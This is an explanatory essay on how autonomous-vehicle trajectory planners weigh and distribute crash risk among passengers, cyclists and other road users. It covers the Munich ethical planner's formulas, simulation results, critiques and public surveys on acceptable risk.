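A company that lets its cars accept gaps half a second shorter changes how much danger they create, and for whom. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner, developed at the Technical University of Munich, that estimates this danger separately for each person affected. The planner is then designed to divide the risk fairly between the car's passengers and everyone else.

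### How the planner scores a path

The planner repeats these steps ten times a second:

1. It generates many possible paths and predicts where nearby road users will go.
2. For each path, it estimates the probability p of hitting each road user and the harm H that the crash would do to each person involved, from 0 to 1.
3. It multiplies the two to get each person's risk, R = p × H, and keeps the highest value along the path.
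4. It rejects any path that puts somebody above a maximum acceptable risk, provided that another path stays below this cap.
5. It chooses the remaining path with the lowest total cost, which combines risk, lost progress and discomfort. If every path exceeds the cap, it considers only risk.

H is the probability of a serious injury, which the researchers estimated from US crash records. It depends on whether a vehicle body protects the person and on how sharply the crash changes their speed:

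Δv_A = m_B/(m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s hits a cyclist riding in the same direction at 5 m/s, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg. The crash changes the cyclist's speed by 4.7 m/s and the car's by 0.3 m/s. The planner ignores age, sex and damage to property.

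Four principles determine the cost of risk when n people are involved:

| Principle | What the planner tries to reduce | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | Average risk | J_B = ΣR_i / n |
| Equality | Average difference in risk between two people | J_E = mean of \|R_i − R_j\| |
| Maximin | Greatest possible harm to anyone, however unlikely | J_M = (highest H)^γ |
| Responsibility | Gives less weight to the risk of people who create the danger | J_R = Σ r_i·R_i, with r_i below 1 |

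The combined cost is

J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − (w_B/n)·J_R

where the weights w set the importance of each principle, and γ scales the harm term to match the others.

Each principle can give absurd results when used alone. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) describes a choice between two options. The first is certain to do the greatest possible harm to two people, and the second gives one of them a 10% chance of slight harm. A planner that followed only the equality principle would choose the first, because both people fare equally badly.

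The responsibility principle could discourage pedestrians from stepping out expecting the car to stop. Since r_i stays below 1, the planner never gains by endangering a rule-breaker. But Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that it can't tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running from an attacker.

### A cyclist, a passenger and six seconds

Suppose the car is behind a cyclist in a narrow one-way street, with a lorry parked on the other side. It can pass close to the cyclist, pass close to the lorry, or wait six seconds until the street widens. In this invented example, passing close to the cyclist has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting them, with a harm score of 0.2, so the cyclist's risk is 20 in 100 million. Passing close to the lorry cuts the chance of hitting the cyclist to a tenth, but adds a 1.6-in-a-million chance of hitting the lorry, with a harm score of 0.05 for the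 passenger.

| Option | Delay | Cyclist's risk (per 100 million) | Passenger's risk (per 100 million) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | None | 20 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Pass close to the lorry | None | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Wait | 6 s | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A selfish planner, which minimises only the passenger's risk, would squeeze past the cyclist. This also saves the most time, so the passenger gains both safety and time while the cyclist is put at greater risk. The Bayes and equality principles both favour waiting. Maximin doesn't distinguish between the options, because each has some chance of the same injury to the cyclist, but it would favour passing more slowly.

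A cap of 10 in 100 million rules out the close pass to the cyclist but still allows the pass by the lorry. Whether the car makes that pass or waits depends on how much weight it gives to saving six seconds. Geisslinger and colleagues leave both the cap and the weights for society to decide.

The cap on risk is the same whatever anyone gains from taking the risk, so a car could come just as close to the limit to save one second as to save ten minutes. At the exchange rate in the insurers' section, saving six seconds justifies an added risk of death of only 0.24 in 100 million. The cap also applies to each plan separately, unlike the budget β, so risks below it can add up over a journey.

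Geisslinger tested the same cap in a simulation with a slow scooter on a rural road and heavy oncoming traffic. Without the cap, the car overtook because the planner's penalty for driving slowly outweighed the risk. With the cap, it stayed behind the scooter. The planner had a horizon of two seconds, and further tests showed that one second was too short to assess the danger of overtaking properly. A cap therefore offers little protection against dangers beyond the planner's horizon.

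### Results in simulation

In 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one and a baseline that ignored risk. With equal weights for the Bayes, equality and maximin principles, their planner reduced the highest risks to other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, while the car's own risk stayed similar to the selfish planner's. Geisslinger's thesis repeated the comparison with weights from a survey. The table shows the sum of the harm scores from all the simulated crashes, without a cap.

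| Planner | People in the car | Pedestrians, cyclists and other unprotected people | People in other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined principles | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Baseline | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |

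Even the selfish planner caused 46% less harm than the baseline. The combined planner caused only 2% less total harm than the selfish one, but distributed it differently. Unprotected people suffered 56% less harm, people in the car 6% more, and people in other vehicles 34% more. People in other vehicles suffered about twice as much of the extra harm as the automated car's passengers did, although Geisslinger describes the change as a shift of harm from vulnerable people to the automated car. These totals come from a small number of crashes in deliberately difficult scenarios, so they don't predict injury rates on real roads.

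Adding a risk cap to the combined planner reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00 at the best setting, one in 100,000. A stricter cap of one in a million gave 12.73. Other vehicles in the simulation follow fixed paths and don't brake for the car, so slowing down or stopping can cause a crash. Average speed rose slightly with stricter caps. The simulation therefore can't show how much time a real car would lose by taking less risk.

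The fixed paths also prevented a meaningful test of the responsibility principle. The risk estimates account for uncertainty about where other road users will go, but not for errors in detecting them. The university, TUM, planned to follow the simulations with road tests in a research vehicle called EDGAR.

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object that the Munich planner estimates everyone's risk from the information available to the automated car. When a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, it may detect plenty of room while the other driver doesn't know it is there. Their own planner also estimates how well others can predict the car's movements. In 683 simulated scenarios, giving other road users' views of risk the same weight as the car's, instead of counting only the car's, raised the risk to the car by 7.5%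 to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%.

Taking other people into account didn't always slow the car down. In one merge, it accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, and waited for a larger gap when they couldn't. This supports assertive driving that others can anticipate. However, Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, and those drivers didn't react to the car.

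Better estimates would still leave a choice about values. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) concludes that no path is best in every sense, because the ranking depends on how engineers measure risk and how much they accept. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the Munich planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. As Tolksdorf and colleagues summarise it, their complaint is that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles can conflict.

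### The case for accepting small risks

Every car journey puts other people at some risk, and society allows it because people need to travel. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that speed limits and rules on following distance already balance risk against traffic flow. On this view, automated driving only makes an existing trade-off explicit.

Delay also harms people who never agreed to it. If an automated car waits too long at a side road, the drivers behind may lose pay or miss a hospital appointment. So a company can't avoid harming bystanders simply by making its cars more cautious.

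Another argument is reciprocity. The cyclist in the example may take a taxi tomorrow and benefit from the same small risks that others accept today. This argument is reasonable if the risks and benefits roughly balance over time. It is less convincing for a child who walks to school past robotaxis every day and never rides in one.

Some engineers go further and treat too little risk as a fault. *Spatial-temporal risk field-based coupled dynamic-static driving risk assessment and trajectory planning* (2025) describes a planner with upper and lower limits on risk. In one example from recorded traffic, the risk falls below the lower limit if the vehicle behind is more than 18 metres away. The paper calls this overly conservative and suggests accepting a shorter distance for efficiency, as real drivers do. But the fact that drivers tolerate a risk doesn't show that the people they endanger have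 reason to accept it.

In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020), Goodall argues that engineers should treat such everyday choices as risk management. Goodall discusses a Google patent in which a car is waiting behind a truck that hides the traffic light. Moving left would give the car a better view but carries a small risk of a crash. In the patent, being hit by an oncoming vehicle has a score of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01%, which gives a risk of 2. If the planned route turns right, moving left is certain to interfere with the turn, which has a score of 50.

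On those figures, an awkward right turn counts 25 times as much as a one-in-10,000 chance of a collision, so 400 awkward turns are as bad as one actual collision. The figures are only illustrative, but they show how easily inconvenience can outweigh danger when both are on one scale, even when nobody intended to give a crash so little weight.

### Why a favourable sum may not be enough

At the official values of time and life, saving six seconds for each of 420 million passengers is worth as much as one cyclist's life. Some people reject adding up small benefits this way, because no passenger would have much reason to complain about a six-second wait, while the cyclist loses their life. Supporters can reply that before anyone sets off, each cyclist faces only a tiny risk, and that most would accept it for a transport system that serves them well.

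That reply depends on the cyclist getting something in return. *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* proposes the kind of risk-benefit analysis that regulators use to approve medicines. But patients can refuse a medicine, and those who take it usually get the benefit as well as the side effects, whereas a cyclist can't refuse a close pass and the benefit goes to somebody else.

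The same distinction makes the pass by the lorry easier to justify than its average risk suggests. The passenger who saves six seconds also bears most of the added danger, while the cyclist's risk rises only from 1 to 2 in 100 million. The pass would be easier still to justify if the passenger had knowingly chosen the risk.

Koopman and Widen argue that a car needs more than a favourable overall balance of risk to be acceptably safe. It must also avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people, avoid negligent driving, and meet safety standards, regulations and requirements of fairness. In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, Koopman says that a company should meet all such conditions before it optimises anything else, including profit. A fleet that halved total injuries but doubled those among cyclists would fail because it shifted risk onto vulnerable people.

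These conditions still don't set a limit on added risk, and the law doesn't set a clear one either. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that UN and EU rules require the absence of "unreasonable" risk, while parts of a German regulation imply that there must be no risk at all.

### One driver's habit and a whole fleet

*Never Mind the Trolley* (Himmelreich, 2018) argues that everyday situations such as crosswalks and left turns matter partly because of their scale. If each close pass has a one-in-100-million chance of killing a cyclist, a person who makes two a day for fifty years has about a one-in-2,700 chance of ever causing a death this way. At the same risk per pass, a company with 10,000 cars that each make fifty close passes a day should expect a death every 200 days.

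A pass by one of the company's cars is as dangerous as the same pass by a human driver, and a million human drivers with the same habit would cause even more deaths. But none of those drivers chose the total, and each can reasonably expect never to kill anybody. The company can estimate the number of deaths in advance and reduce it with a software update, so it has a stronger duty to justify the habit.

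A mistake shared by a whole fleet, like a flaw in Tesla's rolling-stop rule, can also concentrate risk on one group. If one company's software underestimates the width of cargo bikes, the people who ride them will bear most of the consequences, and a total for all cyclists could hide this.

This doesn't mean that a foreseeable death always makes a policy wrong. Governments set speed limits knowing that some people will die at the speeds they allow. But cyclists and pedestrians can vote for those governments, while a robotaxi company answers mainly to its owners and customers. Himmelreich argues that such questions need a political answer rather than a purely moral one, and adds in *Ethical challenges self driving cars will face every day* that a city or society has to agree on how to balance people's competing interests.

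### Making people drive more like robots

Some philosophers suggest adapting human driving to automated cars rather than the other way round, for example by fitting speed limiters and alcohol locks to ordinary cars. They argue that whichever kind of driver behaves better should set the standard. An automated car might then take its turn more promptly at a four-way stop, and human drivers would have to stop speeding.

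The obvious objection to speed limiters is that they restrict freedom. Defenders of limiters reply that drivers have no legal or moral right to speed, so a limiter takes away only their physical ability to speed. They also argue that if automated driving proves much safer, people who still drive themselves should take extra precautions, because they are choosing the more dangerous option.

Speed limiters would weaken the argument that automated cars must speed to keep up with traffic. But limiters would do little for a car waiting to merge, since slower traffic doesn't necessarily leave longer gaps. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023) notes that every strategy proposed for mixing automated and human traffic has drawbacks for values such as safety, democracy and accountability.

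### What riders and the public want

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested the assumption that aggressive drivers want aggressive cars. Participants tended to prefer a car that drove significantly more defensively than they did. They chose the style they believed was their own, but they actually drove more aggressively. A company that asked customers whether its cars should drive like them could therefore build cars too aggressive for those customers.

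Trust may change this preference. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* reports that people who trusted the technology wanted a car about as aggressive as their own driving, with no significant difference between their scores for the two. In *Investigating Users’ Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation*, Sajednia, Akash and colleagues used a driving simulator to study driver-assistance systems that adapted their style, and they note that preferences also depend on the situation. A car that feels overcautious to a regular customer may suit a first-time passenger, but the cyclist beside it faces the same danger whoever is inside.

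Other surveys ask how cars should divide risk among everyone on the road. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, showed a representative sample of Germans interactive pictures of ordinary traffic and asked how an automated car should drive. Participants' choices differed significantly from simply avoiding collisions. According to Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving*, most participants knew which position gave the lowest chance of a collision. They accepted a higher chance, even for themselves, so that a crash would involve fewer people.

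Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, found similar preferences among almost 11,000 people in eight countries. In every country, the vast majority departed from the principle of minimising the probability of an accident. That principle has a troubling result in the street with the parked lorry. A car following it would pass close to the cyclist, with a one-in-a-million chance of a crash, rather than close to the lorry, where the chance is 1.7 in a million.

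These findings are more encouraging than the earlier research Geisslinger cites, in which people agreed that cars should minimise overall risk but preferred to ride in one that protected them first. People may be more generous when asked to accept a slightly higher risk than when they imagine certain death, and more generous in a survey than when they buy a car.

Geisslinger's survey provided the weights for the Munich planner. Each of its nine questions offered two ways to divide risk between two strangers, with harm rated on a scale where 1 is the greatest possible harm. In one question, option A gave the first person an 80% chance of harm rated 0.6 and left the second unharmed. Option B gave the first person a 70% chance of harm rated 0.4 and the second a 20% chance of harm rated 1. The total risk is 0.48 in both, so the Bayes principle favours neither option. Equality favours B, while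 maximin favours A because it avoids the worst injury.

After removing people who answered too quickly, Geisslinger used the replies of 247 participants, mostly men and mostly from Germany. On average, they gave 53.5% of the weight to total risk, 34.7% to the worst possible harm and 11.7% to equality. Individual answers varied widely, but a combination of the three principles could reproduce all nine answers for 80.6% of participants, compared with about 7% if people had answered at random.

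The weights may not suit ordinary driving. The survey used probabilities such as 20% and 80%, whereas a close pass may carry a risk of one in several million. Someone who would do a lot to prevent a 20% chance of the worst injury might care much less about a one-in-a-million chance. The maximin principle does not account for that difference, and using it alone caused almost as much harm in the simulation as using the planner that left out risk entirely.

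The survey also left out time, so it can't show how much risk people would accept to avoid a delay. The RAC poll in Britain covered traffic flow, but only motorists took part. Geisslinger's design could be a better starting point because participants judge the options without knowing which of the two people they would be. A new version could add a delay to one option and make the two people a passenger and a cyclist.
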